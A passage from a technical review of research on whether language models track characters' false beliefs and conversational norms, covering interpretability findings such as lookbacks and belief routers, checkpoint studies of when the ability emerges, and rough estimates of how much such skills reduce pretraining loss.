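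The researchers also steered the base models, using the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers. Steering raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter base Llama-2 from 44 to 88 percent on false beliefs and from 52 to 85 percent on true beliefs. Part of the benefit probably came from better question answering, because the true-belief questions are about a character who saw everything, and a model can answer them without a theory of other minds. The unsteered 7-billion-parameter base model scored exactly 44 percent on both versions of every task, which suggests that it was choosing options by their position.

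### How a model looks up what Bob believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to trace the whole computation. They worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated the experiments on two other tuned models. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The researchers asked the model what one of them believes a container holds, and told it to answer "unknown" if that person can't know.

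When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model seems to proceed as follows.

1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla is the second character, the cup the second container and coffee the second drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup alongside the mark for the drink. This binds the three together.
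3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it uses their marks to find the drink stored with them. This yields only the mark "second drink".
4. It uses that mark to go back to the second drink and retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks" because attention heads at the end of the prompt look back to an earlier word with a matching label.

They tested this account with a second story in which Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were new, so the answer was "tea". They copied the activations at the final token of the second story into the first, one layer at a time. At the late layers, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as we would expect if the model had already retrieved the word.

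In the middle layers, the answer changed to "beer", which is not the correct answer in either story. The copied activations evidently encoded "the first drink", and the first drink in the original story was Bob's beer. If the model had carried the word itself forward, it would not have answered "beer".

| What the researchers replaced | Layers | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final token, from the story with new drinks | 34–52 | "coffee" to "beer" |
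| Final token, from the story with new drinks | After 56 | "coffee" to "tea" |
| Both drink words, from a story with the two sentences in reverse order | 33–38 | "coffee" to "beer" |
| Sentence on who can see whom | 10–23 | "unknown" to the drink |
| Question and answer tokens | After 31 | "unknown" to the drink |
| Both of the last two | From 10 onwards | "unknown" to the drink |

In the third row, each drink word received activations from the same word in the other story, so only its marks changed. "Beer" now had the marks of the second character and second container, and the model answered "beer" when asked about Carla.

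The last three rows concern visibility. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer to what Bob believes the cup contains changes from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates a label for the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy there and passes another to the words that follow. The model later uses the matching copies to retrieve the information it needs to update Bob's beliefs. This would explain why replacing either part alone had no effect between layers 24 and 31, while replacing both worked. They couldn't establish exactly what the model retrieves, but it is probably Carla's mark.

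Each test used 80 stories whose questions the model already answered correctly, so the experiments show how the model succeeds but not how often. The model was also given explicit rules for when a character forms a belief. In a preliminary test on BigToM stories, Prakash and colleagues found marks and lookbacks at similar layers, but in different directions of the activations. The model does not seem to keep beliefs in a single place.

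Most of this mechanism isn't specific to beliefs. Finding the drink that goes with Carla and the cup is the same task as finding the price that goes with a customer and an order. Text contains many such pairings, and they alone could be enough for pretraining to reward binding and lookup. The visibility step is closest to reasoning about minds, and models seem to have more trouble with it. In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that eight models, most of them tuned, could usually tell who had perceived an event but often failed to work out what that person therefore believed.

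### What base models do

Prakash and colleagues traced the mechanism only in tuned models but also tested several base models on the same task. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Base, no one sees the other | Tuned, no one sees the other | Base, visibility stated | Tuned, visibility stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 29.7 | 34.9 | 11.7 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 44.6 | 72.2 | 29.3 | 31.0 |
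| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.0 | 94.8 | 6.1 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.5 | 96.2 | 43.3 | 91.2 |

These results don't show that belief tracking comes mostly from tuning, because the prompt was a list of six rules followed by a question, which suits an assistant much better than a model that only continues text. The base version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 answered correctly about 1 percent of the time, far less often than if it had guessed among the drinks in the story, so it probably wasn't answering in the required form.

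Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave base models texts to complete. In one type, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna paint it but not Ben. The text ends with "Carol thinks the cup is". They varied which painter came last, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the most recent color.

Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed this test. The 3-billion Qwen2.5 was right 87 percent of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on who painted last. Three models with about 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families, solved it in either order. The base Qwen2.5 7B, one of these three, scored only 6 percent when it had to follow rules and answer questions about visibility. The stories also differed, but the contrast shows that a question format can badly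 understate what a model learned in pretraining.

Steele and colleagues then looked for the mechanism by searching for a small set of directions in the activations such that copying only those from another sentence would make the model answer with that sentence's color. They found such directions using beliefs, but 89 to 95 percent of the effect carried over to answers about reality. The researchers call this shared store a slot. It holds a value such as "blue" without recording whether it is someone's belief or a fact.

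A second set of directions, called a router, determines which value the model reads out. Suppose Anna believes the cup is blue and it is really red. Copying the router's activations from a question about belief in another sentence into a question about the cup's real color makes the model answer "blue" rather than the color in the other sentence. Belief and reality have separate routers, which point in nearly unrelated directions in all three families.

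If the text states Anna's belief, the model stores the color in the slot directly. If the text says only what she saw, the model has to derive her belief, apparently by a lookback like the one in the tuned models. Changing what she saw changed the answer in 99 percent of the derived cases but hardly changed answers about stated beliefs. In base models, directions found using one kind of belief recovered 74 to 97 percent of their full effect on the other.

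A search for directions that change a model's answer may find ones the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues checked for this by removing the routers' directions while the models processed sentences, without copying anything in, and found that the models did rely on them. This is the strongest evidence that pretraining alone produces a working distinction between what a character believes and what is true.

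The evidence covers only short sentences built from a few templates. For the half of the task about reality, the base models also needed worked examples in the prompt, written with different wording. Without them, the models tended to complete the sentences with the most recent color. Ordinary text rarely supplies such examples, so the models may separate belief from reality less reliably on web pages than in the experiment, and doing so would reduce loss less there.

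### Damage that spreads

One way to look for the removal share of belief tracking is to find the parameters that this tracking depends on and perturb them. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) found and perturbed very sparse patterns of such parameters, and performance on theory of mind tasks fell.

But the same changes impaired the models' ability to locate information in the context and to understand language. In models that use rotary position encoding, a common way of representing each token's position in a text, the changes damaged the activations this encoding depends on. A rise in loss after such damage would partly reflect impaired processing of word order, so it would greatly overstate what belief tracking contributes. The cruder method of erasing part of speech in the *LEACE* experiment had the same problem.

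Steele and colleagues' routers are a better target because they are small and sit in the activations at the point where the model chooses its answer. Researchers could remove them from a base model and measure the loss on each token of novels or court reports. This would probably still overstate the contribution of beliefs, because Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same arrangement of slot and router also serves counterfactual, fictional and temporal contexts. A model that lost it might do worse on "if the cup were blue" and "last year the cup was blue", which don't require modeling anyone's mind.

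## When does sensitivity to false beliefs appear in training?

Some fully pretrained base models can distinguish a character's false belief from the facts, at least in short test sentences that researchers wrote. Researchers can test checkpoints from earlier in pretraining to find out when this ability develops and compare its timing with that of other skills, such as grammar.

### Where Ed thinks his keys are

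Psychologists have given children false belief tasks since the early 1980s. Three 2026 studies of language models use the same set of false belief stories. In one story, Ed comes home, puts his keys in the hall and leaves his bag in the study. Seana then moves the keys from the hall to the study. Ed sees this in one version and misses it in the other. The passage ends with "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The right next word is "hall" if Ed missed the move and "study" if he saw it.

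The set has 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, or 192 passages. Every passage mentions both locations twice, and the versions vary which is mentioned first and which last, so a model can't succeed by repeating the most recent location.

A base model doesn't need to answer a question in this test. The researchers give it the passage and compare the probabilities of the two locations as the next word:

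log-odds = ln p(starting location) − ln p(final location)

If a model gives "hall" a probability of 0.30 and "study" 0.15, the log-odds are 0.69. The log-odds should be positive when Ed missed the move and negative when he saw it. Accuracy is the percentage of passages in which the sign is correct.

A model can be sensitive to what Ed saw without being accurate. Suppose its log-odds for "hall" are 2.0 when he missed the move and 1.0 when he saw it. It favors "hall" both times, so its accuracy is 50 percent. A model whose log-odds are always 1.5 has the same accuracy. But if the two locations are the only candidates and the text always follows Ed's belief, the first model's average loss on that word is 0.72 nats and the second's is 0.95. Pretraining can therefore reward sensitivity that doesn't show up in accuracy.

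### Forty-one models

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the 192 passages through 41 open-weight models from five families, about half of which were tuned further after pretraining. After correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 41 had log-odds that depended on what the character knew, always in the right direction.

The best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and the average was 56.4 percent. Of 613 people who each completed one passage, 82.7 percent got it right.

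Neither the amount of training text nor later tuning had a significant effect of its own, but each tenfold increase in parameters went with a gain of about 8 percentage points. At that rate, a model ten times the size of the best one, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, would roughly match people. However, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did worse than the 13-billion one, and when the researchers tried seven more models, most with about 70 billion parameters, the best reached only 73.4 percent. They left out the strongest commercial models because too little is known about how companies train them.

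Trott and colleagues also tested whether the models' log-odds could account for people's answers. For every model, whether the character saw the move still helped to predict those answers after the researchers controlled for the log-odds. People were evidently using the story in a way that none of these models fully captured.

### A late and uneven start

To see when sensitivity to false beliefs appears, Rivière and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion. The Pythia models had trained on about 300 billion tokens and the OLMo 2 models on 4 to 5 trillion.

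Pythia models of every size stayed at chance. The smallest OLMo 2 model hardly improved either, despite training on a lot of text. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved much, towards the end of the first and main stage of pretraining. A model seems to need both size and data, which may be why Trott and colleagues found no benefit from data when they tested for an effect that was the same at every size. The two families also trained on different text, so the number of tokens may not fully explain the difference between them.

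*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) compares sensitivity to false beliefs with grammatical ability. Its grammar test, BLiMP, measures how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one that differs in one respect. The test covers 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 passed 80 percent on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens of training, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the false belief task.

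The gap is therefore at least 12-fold, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers put it at 25-fold. By either figure, Pythia's pretraining ended at about the point where OLMo 2 was starting to succeed. Accuracy on grammar also stayed high once it rose, while accuracy on the false belief task fluctuated for the rest of pretraining.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues report the accuracy of four OLMo 2 models at the end of pretraining, separately for each kind of passage. The table uses their figures to show how often each model gave the starting location the higher probability. A model that tracked beliefs perfectly would have 100 percent in both "missed it" columns and 0 percent in both "saw it" columns.

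| Parameters | "Thinks", missed it | "Thinks", saw it | "Goes to get", missed it | "Goes to get", saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that scale improves accuracy on false beliefs and reduces it on true ones, and the accuracies follow that pattern from 7 billion parameters up. But larger models also choose the starting location more often overall, which produces the same pattern whether or not a model tracks beliefs.

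Subtracting the "saw it" column from the "missed it" column removes most of this general preference. Averaged over the two endings, the difference rises with model size, from 3 points to 15, 28 and then 46, compared with about 65 for people. So sensitivity to what the character saw increased steadily with size during pretraining, even though accuracy on one kind of passage fell sharply.

The table implies an overall accuracy of 64 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model and 73 percent for the 32-billion-parameter one, but Trott and colleagues found the opposite order. The two teams probably used different checkpoints, and they calculated the probabilities of multi-token words differently, so small differences between models on this task don't mean much.

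### The effect of the word "thinks"

The models were much more accurate on false beliefs when the passage ended with "thinks". Averaged over its checkpoints, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 in the study by Rivière and colleagues was right about false beliefs 67.5 percent of the time with "thinks" and 29.5 percent without it. Without the verb, it rose slightly above chance only at the end of training. At about the same time, its accuracy with "thinks" suddenly dropped on passages where the character had seen the move. We would expect both changes if the model had begun to favor the starting location more strongly.

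The verb "thinks" suggests that Ed may be wrong, because a writer who knows he is right would usually write "Ed knows the keys are in the study". Models could learn this from how often each verb introduces a mistaken belief.

Trott and colleagues found that the verb shifted people's answers towards the starting location about as much as it shifted the typical model's, but what the character had seen affected people's answers far more than any model's.

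Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the influence of the verb "thinks" by steering a tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They took the average difference in activations between passages with and without the verb, then added it to the model's activations on passages without the verb. The model became more accurate when the character had missed the move and less accurate when the character had seen it.

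Relying on the verb as a cue probably lowers a model's loss on ordinary text. It misleads the model in odd passages where Ed watches Seana move the keys and the writer then says that he "thinks" they are somewhere. Real writers have little reason to phrase it that way, so getting such passages wrong adds almost nothing to the model's pretraining loss.

### Asking about Seana

Rivière and colleagues separated belief tracking from simpler habits by ending the same stories with the other character's belief, as in "Seana thinks the keys are in the". Seana moved the keys herself, so she always knows where they are.

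The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave the starting location the higher probability, and it favored that location more strongly when Ed had missed the move, even though his ignorance doesn't affect what Seana believes. Part of what looks like tracking Ed's belief must therefore be a response to any story in which somebody misses something.

The model also followed the events only partly. It could usually complete sentences about where the object was at the start and end of the story, and about who had moved it. But when completing a sentence about who had put the object in its first location, it tended to name the person who moved it later. A model seems unlikely to work out Ed's belief properly without knowing that Ed put the keys in the hall.

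Other evidence, however, suggests that models do track beliefs. Base models with about 7 billion parameters could work out what Carol believed about the painted cup in Steele and colleagues' sentences, where a rule based on the presence of words like "not" can't give the answer. Those sentences are much shorter than the stories about Ed and don't resemble the classic test. In simple cases, models may be able to link a character to what that character saw, while in longer stories they may rely more on cues such as "thinks".

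Another possible shortcut is having seen similar tests in training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's public training data and are confident that it doesn't contain the 192 passages. But stories with the same plot are common in writing about psychology, and a model could have learned from them that the character looks in the wrong place. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest testing this by pretraining models on text without such stories.

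### Small changes to old tests

The dispute about shortcuts began in early 2023, when a study claimed that GPT-3.5 solved classic false belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed a detail in each of the same stories.

In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly gave a 99 percent probability that she believes it contains chocolate. It still gave 95 percent when the bag was transparent, 98 percent when Sam couldn't read, and 87 percent when she had filled the bag and written the label herself.

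Ullman also asked about the character who moves the object, much as Rivière and colleagues did three years later. In his story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box, and GPT-3.5 assigned a 99 percent probability to Mark thinking the cat is in the basket. This result is harder to interpret because the story also includes a statement that John and Mark don't know what happened while they were away.

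Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. If a program gets a hundred small multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably memorized the answers instead of learning to multiply. That is a sensible standard for deciding what a model has learned, but the loss weights each kind of case by how often it occurs in the training text, and stories about transparent bags with the wrong label are rare. A shortcut that fails on them could still provide nearly all of the available reduction in loss.

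Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement over theory of mind in these models to whether the question is if a model gives the same answers as people or if it computes them in the same way. Pretraining directly rewards only the answers. They also warn that altered stories may test general reasoning more than understanding of minds. For example, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found that models often failed the transparent-container story because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. A model could make that mistake and still be good at tracking beliefs.

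### What later training adds

Tuning after pretraining made the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 much better at false beliefs in passages without "thinks", where it had been weakest, but hardly changed its results on passages with the verb.

Across 17 open-weight models, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that training to follow instructions partly closed the gap between false belief passages with and without "thinks", but training aimed at reasoning widened it again. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, tuning clearly lowered accuracy on true beliefs. Training on the task itself may work better. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, produced gains that carried over to new kinds of theory of mind tests.

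Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, now solve most of Ullman's altered stories. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories with the same alterations, in case the models had seen the originals in training. They tested four reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude.

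All four models did well on five of the seven twists. Claude scored 100 percent on those ten questions with reasoning on and 70 percent with it off. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning mainly makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already find.

The models nearly always failed the other two twists, in which the character can see the object after returning to the room. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look for the flower on the chest.

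De Haan and colleagues suggest that models fail here because they can't picture the scene. We would also expect Claude's answer from a model that recognizes a familiar plot and stops checking the details. On an established benchmark, OpenAI's o1-preview got every false belief question right but only 36 percent of the true belief ones. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, got 38.5 percent of the false belief questions right and 80.5 percent of the true belief ones. o1-preview's gain on false beliefs came with a large loss on true ones, as it did for the larger OLMo 2 models during pretraining.

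Newer models may handle these stories better, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes frontier models' performance as brittle when a test's format changes. None of these results comes from a base model.

### Late learning and the size of the saving

Models learn to predict what mistaken characters will do long after they learn grammar. We would expect this order if models first learn the skills that reduce loss most, and if tracking false beliefs reduces it only a little. Grammar helps predict words in nearly every sentence. If tracking a character's mistaken belief settled a choice between two equally likely words on one token in 100,000, it would save only about 0.000007 nats per token on average.

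But we can't infer the size of the saving from the delay. In the simplest version of that theory, a model learns each skill after seeing it a fixed number of times, so a skill that takes 12 times as much text to learn is 12 times rarer. Stories like Ed's are surely far more than 12 times rarer than sentences that need grammar, even though some BLiMP phenomena are uncommon. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 therefore learned the task earlier than this version predicts.

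One explanation is that the model built the skill mostly from others that are useful much more often, such as tracking which object goes with which person and learning what "thinks" implies. Most of the learning could then have come from reducing loss on text that has nothing to do with false beliefs. The skill's difficulty, however, may have delayed it.

The choice of measure also affects when sensitivity seems to appear. Accuracy changes only when the log-odds cross zero, so a model could become steadily more sensitive for a trillion tokens before its accuracy changed. For the same reason, a small shift in the model's preference towards the starting location can look like a sudden loss of understanding on some passages and a sudden gain on others. The log-odds show gradual learning better and are more closely related to the loss.

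Estimating how much this skill reduces loss requires knowing how often words in ordinary text depend on someone's mistaken belief, and how much better a model predicts those words once it has the skill. None of the three studies measured either quantity. OLMo 2 would be a good model to test because its training text is public and its checkpoints cover the period in which the skill appears. Researchers could collect passages from novels and news reports in which someone acts on outdated information, then track the loss across checkpoints on the words that reveal the mistake.

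## Do models use intentions and conversational norms to predict text?

Nearly every sentence depends on what its writer is trying to do, while few words in ordinary text depend on somebody's mistaken belief. Almost all writers share some of these aims. In 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation generally cooperate and expect each other to. He described this cooperation as a set of maxims: speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, not say what they believe to be false, be relevant, and be clear and brief.

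Such norms affect which sentence comes next. Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat", which is redundant, or "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it. "One is orange" is much more likely. A model can use this pattern without inferring anything about the particular writer. If all writers avoided redundancy to the same degree, the norm's information share would be zero, because details about one writer would add nothing, but its removal share could still be large.

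Openly breaking a norm reveals more about the individual. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a colleague over lunch whether they have talked to the boss about a promotion. The colleague answers, "I really like this food." The listener will probably infer that the colleague hasn't asked and would rather not discuss it. Grice called such an implied meaning an implicature. A model that made the same inference could predict a change of subject.

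### Which reply is more probable?

Askari and colleagues started from a test for children in which two puppets answer the same question and one answer breaks a conversational norm. They used GPT-4 to help expand the test's 25 conversations to 2,250. A model passed an item if it gave the better answer a higher average log-probability per token. The negative of that average is the next-token loss on the answer, so the test directly measures whether a model predicts cooperative replies better.

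The table shows the percentage of correct choices made by two models and by eight children aged about six or seven, who took the original test. One model has GPT-2's design and trained on at most 100 million tokens. The other, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, trained on 3 trillion.

| Norm | Reply that breaks it | GPT-2 design | OLMo | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be informative | "In a cup", when asked how you prefer your tea | 60 | 76 | 58 |
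| Avoid redundancy | "He wears clothes", about your best friend | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| Be truthful | "I live on the moon" | 76 | 83 | 100 |
| Be relevant | "I know your name", when asked what games you know | 72 | 84 | 100 |
| Be polite | "I hate it", about a friend's dress | 76 | 67 | 93 |

Four models trained on at most 10 million tokens averaged 48 and 47 percent on the first two norms, slightly worse than guessing. OLMo did better than the children on both, but favored polite replies less than a model trained on 30,000 times less text. OLMo may still be predicting text well, since rude replies are common on the web, while the small models learned mostly from language that children hear.

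The test can't separate the use of conversational norms from word statistics. Few people write that they live on the moon, so a model can prefer "I live in London" without any notion of truthfulness. Askari and colleagues acknowledge that common phrases may have influenced the scores. They suggest adding contexts that make the odd reply appropriate, such as a place where everyone except Peter is naked. If a model's preference changed with the context, word frequency alone couldn't explain the change.

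### What an ideal predictor would reveal

If writers avoid redundancy, their choice of sentences contains information about what the sentences mean. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is, as "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) set out to prove, in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, that a perfect predictor's probabilities reveal which sentences entail which. They assume that a writer with given beliefs chooses a text with probability

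p(text | beliefs) ∝ exp(α × information − cost)

Here information is how much a listener learns from the text about what the writer believes, cost is something like length, and α is a positive constant. The listener forgets nothing, so repeating a point adds no information. A language model has access only to the average over writers with different beliefs, as in Andreas's account.

Suppose a writer has just written x, "I have two cats". Adding y, "I have a cat", would convey no information, so its probability relative to stopping depends only on its cost. The same is true if the writer has just written y and considers repeating it. So if x entails y, the two ratios are equal:

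p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

With invented numbers, the writer might stop after "I have two cats" with probability 0.40 and add "I have a cat" with probability 0.02, so adding the sentence is 1/20 as likely as stopping. After "I have a cat", the writer might stop with probability 0.30 and repeat the sentence with probability 0.015, which is also a ratio of 1/20. The score is the logarithm of the first ratio minus the logarithm of the second. Here it is zero, which indicates that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

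"One is orange" does convey something new. If it follows "I have two cats" with probability 0.08, the first ratio is 1 to 5. If writers repeat "One is orange" only a hundredth as often as they stop after it, the score is ln 20, or 3.0, and the test indicates no entailment. A later erratum adds that a sentence that nearly contradicts the first can also score about zero, even though it isn't entailed, because the few writers who could truthfully add it have a strong reason to.

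The proof is a partial answer to Bender and Koller's argument that text alone can't teach meaning. Writers' aims leave traces of meaning in the text, and an ideal predictor would have to reproduce them. But Merrill and colleagues doubted that real models would learn enough for the test to work. Running the test by counting sentences would require a corpus of about 10 billion sentences to test four-word sentences, and about 10 million times as many to test ten-word sentences. A neural model can generalize to sentences it has never seen, but half of the test depends on how likely a writer is to say the same thing twice in a row. Writers almost never do this, so a model can get that probability badly wrong with almost no increase in loss.

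### Real writers repeat themselves

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the test on real models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* They used the smallest and largest models from six families, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, and four general collections of sentence pairs labeled for entailment. The scores distinguished entailed pairs from others better than chance or sentence length did, but in the opposite direction from the theory. Entailed sentences tended to be more likely to follow than the theory predicts.

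The reversal wasn't universal. The original test worked better on artificial pairs that depended on "and" or "or", and pairs about numbers mostly fit it too. Pairs that depended on "all" and "some", or on rephrasing a sentence in the passive, showed the same reversal as the general collections.

To find out whether writers were responsible, the researchers looked for redundancy in six kinds of text. They took runs of six sentences and used two classifiers, then a manual check, to find those in which the first five sentences entailed the sixth. This was true of 0.24 percent of runs in Wikipedia, 0.50 percent in Yelp reviews and 1.88 percent in one news collection. If a writer could always have used the space to convey another 10 nats of information, the theory would predict a rate of about 0.005 percent, roughly one-fiftieth of Wikipedia's.

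About 44 percent of the redundant sentences repeated an earlier statement, and about 36 percent were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer complained about watery oysters that tasted of salt water, then ended by being "fairly disappointed" in them. Such a conclusion adds no facts, but it tells the reader the reviewer's overall judgment. A model that learned Grice's norm in its simplest form would therefore predict reviews worse than one that learned when reviewers summarize.

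Merrill and colleagues considered two explanations for the reversal. The first is that writers may repeat themselves in case the reader missed something. Repeating the first sentence several times before running the test should remove that motive and restore the predicted direction, but it didn't. The second is that writers may give a good explanation along with a conclusion because it makes the conclusion easier to take in. This could produce the reversal, but it doesn't explain why "and" and "or" behave differently.

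Transformers' tendency to copy could also be responsible, since an entailed sentence probably shares more words with the sentence before it. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia improved sharply on the reversed test after about 1 billion tokens of training, around when Pythia models develop induction heads. Models with lower loss on web pages also did better on the reversed test. We would expect this if predicting text requires some grasp of entailment, but better models are also better at copying.

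Even if models do learn when writers are redundant, the direct saving is probably small. Suppose writers restate the context in 0.5 percent of sentences, as in the Yelp reviews, and a model without the norm expects them to do so in 5 percent. If its predictions are otherwise perfect, its excess loss per sentence is

0.005 × ln(0.005/0.05) + 0.995 × ln(0.995/0.95) = 0.035 nats

In sentences of 25 tokens, that is about 0.001 nats per token. The 5 percent is a guess, and the estimate covers only one norm. Relevance probably matters far more, but it is hard to separate from staying on topic.

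### Explaining what a speaker meant

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines how well models recognize speakers' intentions, an ability linguists call pragmatic competence, at different stages of training. The researchers built 650 short dialogues in which the same remark has two possible replies. For example, a colleague asked on a Friday whether they are going to the gym might say yes, they've been slacking off, or might say, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The models had to explain the intention behind each reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 scored the explanations out of 10.

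Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers, raised the scores. Preference training, which trains a model to give answers that judges prefer, generally raised them to 8 or more. These gains may partly reflect better explanations rather than better understanding, because GPT-4o drafted the reference answers and tuned models write more like GPT-4o.

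Among base models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 66 percent of direct comparisons, although both had trained on the same text. Yu and colleagues argue that the amount of training text also matters. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 6.48, while the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, pretrained on 4 trillion, averaged 6.13.

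Yu and colleagues also repeated an older test on base models. The test measures whether a model recognizes implied answers, such as "no" when someone who is asked whether they finished a report says that they had a really busy weekend. Random guessing would score 50 percent, and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had scored 57.7 percent.

| Base model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
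| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 69.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 71.7% |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 5 trillion | 70.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 75.5% |

Accuracy mostly rises with size. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 scores below the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 here, though it scored higher on the explanations. The two families also trained on different text, so comparing them can't show how much the number of training tokens matters.

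Base models clearly learn something about implied meaning from pretraining, since they have had no other training, but neither of these tests measured how much that knowledge lowers the loss. In a real conversation, nobody writes "this means no" after the remark about the busy weekend. Understanding the remark helps prediction only if it changes the probabilities of what follows, for example by making "Can you send it tomorrow?" more likely.

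### Disabling the units that respond to beliefs

If models use intentions to predict conversation, they may do so with the same components that track beliefs. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in 48 open models. Across the models, accuracy on theory of mind questions correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on questions about implied meaning. It was also a better predictor of that accuracy than scores on grammar and sentence entailment were.

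The researchers then adapted a method from brain imaging to 20 models, half of them base models. They gave each model stories that call for reasoning about a mind and control stories that don't. In one story, Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out running. In a control, a printed bus schedule is out of date. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the first involves a belief. For each unit (one of the numbers that a layer outputs), they compared activations on the two kinds of story just before the answer. They set the units that differed most, at most 1 percent of the total, to zero and tested the model again. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of units that hardly differed.

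They used four sets of stories. The table shows how much more harm came from disabling the selected units than from disabling the comparison units. The values are regression coefficients, not percentage points, and positive values mean more harm.

| Stories used to select the units | Theory of mind tasks | Implied meaning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs and desires | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Economic games | 0.49 | 0.50 |
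| Irony and deception | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Knowingly harmful choices | −0.11 | −0.08 |

In the first two rows, the units that respond to beliefs also matter for implied meaning, which suggests shared components. The effects in the last two rows are indistinguishable from zero. The irony and deception stories are the closest to implied meaning, but the units identified with them showed no special role in either kind of task. These units were mostly in the models' last layers, while those for false beliefs and desires were in the middle and late layers. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this result puzzling. They found belief units that implied meaning relies on, but no separate component for implied meaning itself.

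The shared components may not be specific to minds. Averaged over all the story sets, disabling the units did not reliably harm the models' handling of implied meaning more than their handling of grammar and sentence entailment. The researchers also tested 13 of the models on entity tracking, in which a model must remember which box contains which object. Disabling the units from the first two story sets harmed entity tracking about as much as the social tasks. That fits the lookbacks that Prakash and colleagues traced, which are mostly not specific to beliefs either.

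All of these tasks were multiple choice, so the harm can't be converted into nats. The reply and entailment studies come closer to measuring the loss because they use the probabilities models assign to the next sentence, but neither measured how much modeling the norms reduces the loss on ordinary text. Researchers could disable the belief units in base models, as with Steele and colleagues' routers, and measure the loss on conversations and, for comparison, on computer code. If the shared component mainly tracks which object goes with which name, the loss should rise on code as well.

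## Can a small saving in average loss still teach a skill?

Inferring a writer's opinion or a character's mistaken belief probably lowers a model's average loss by a thousandth of a nat per token or less. A saving this small may still affect what the model learns, because a large training run nudges the weights in the same direction a huge number of times.

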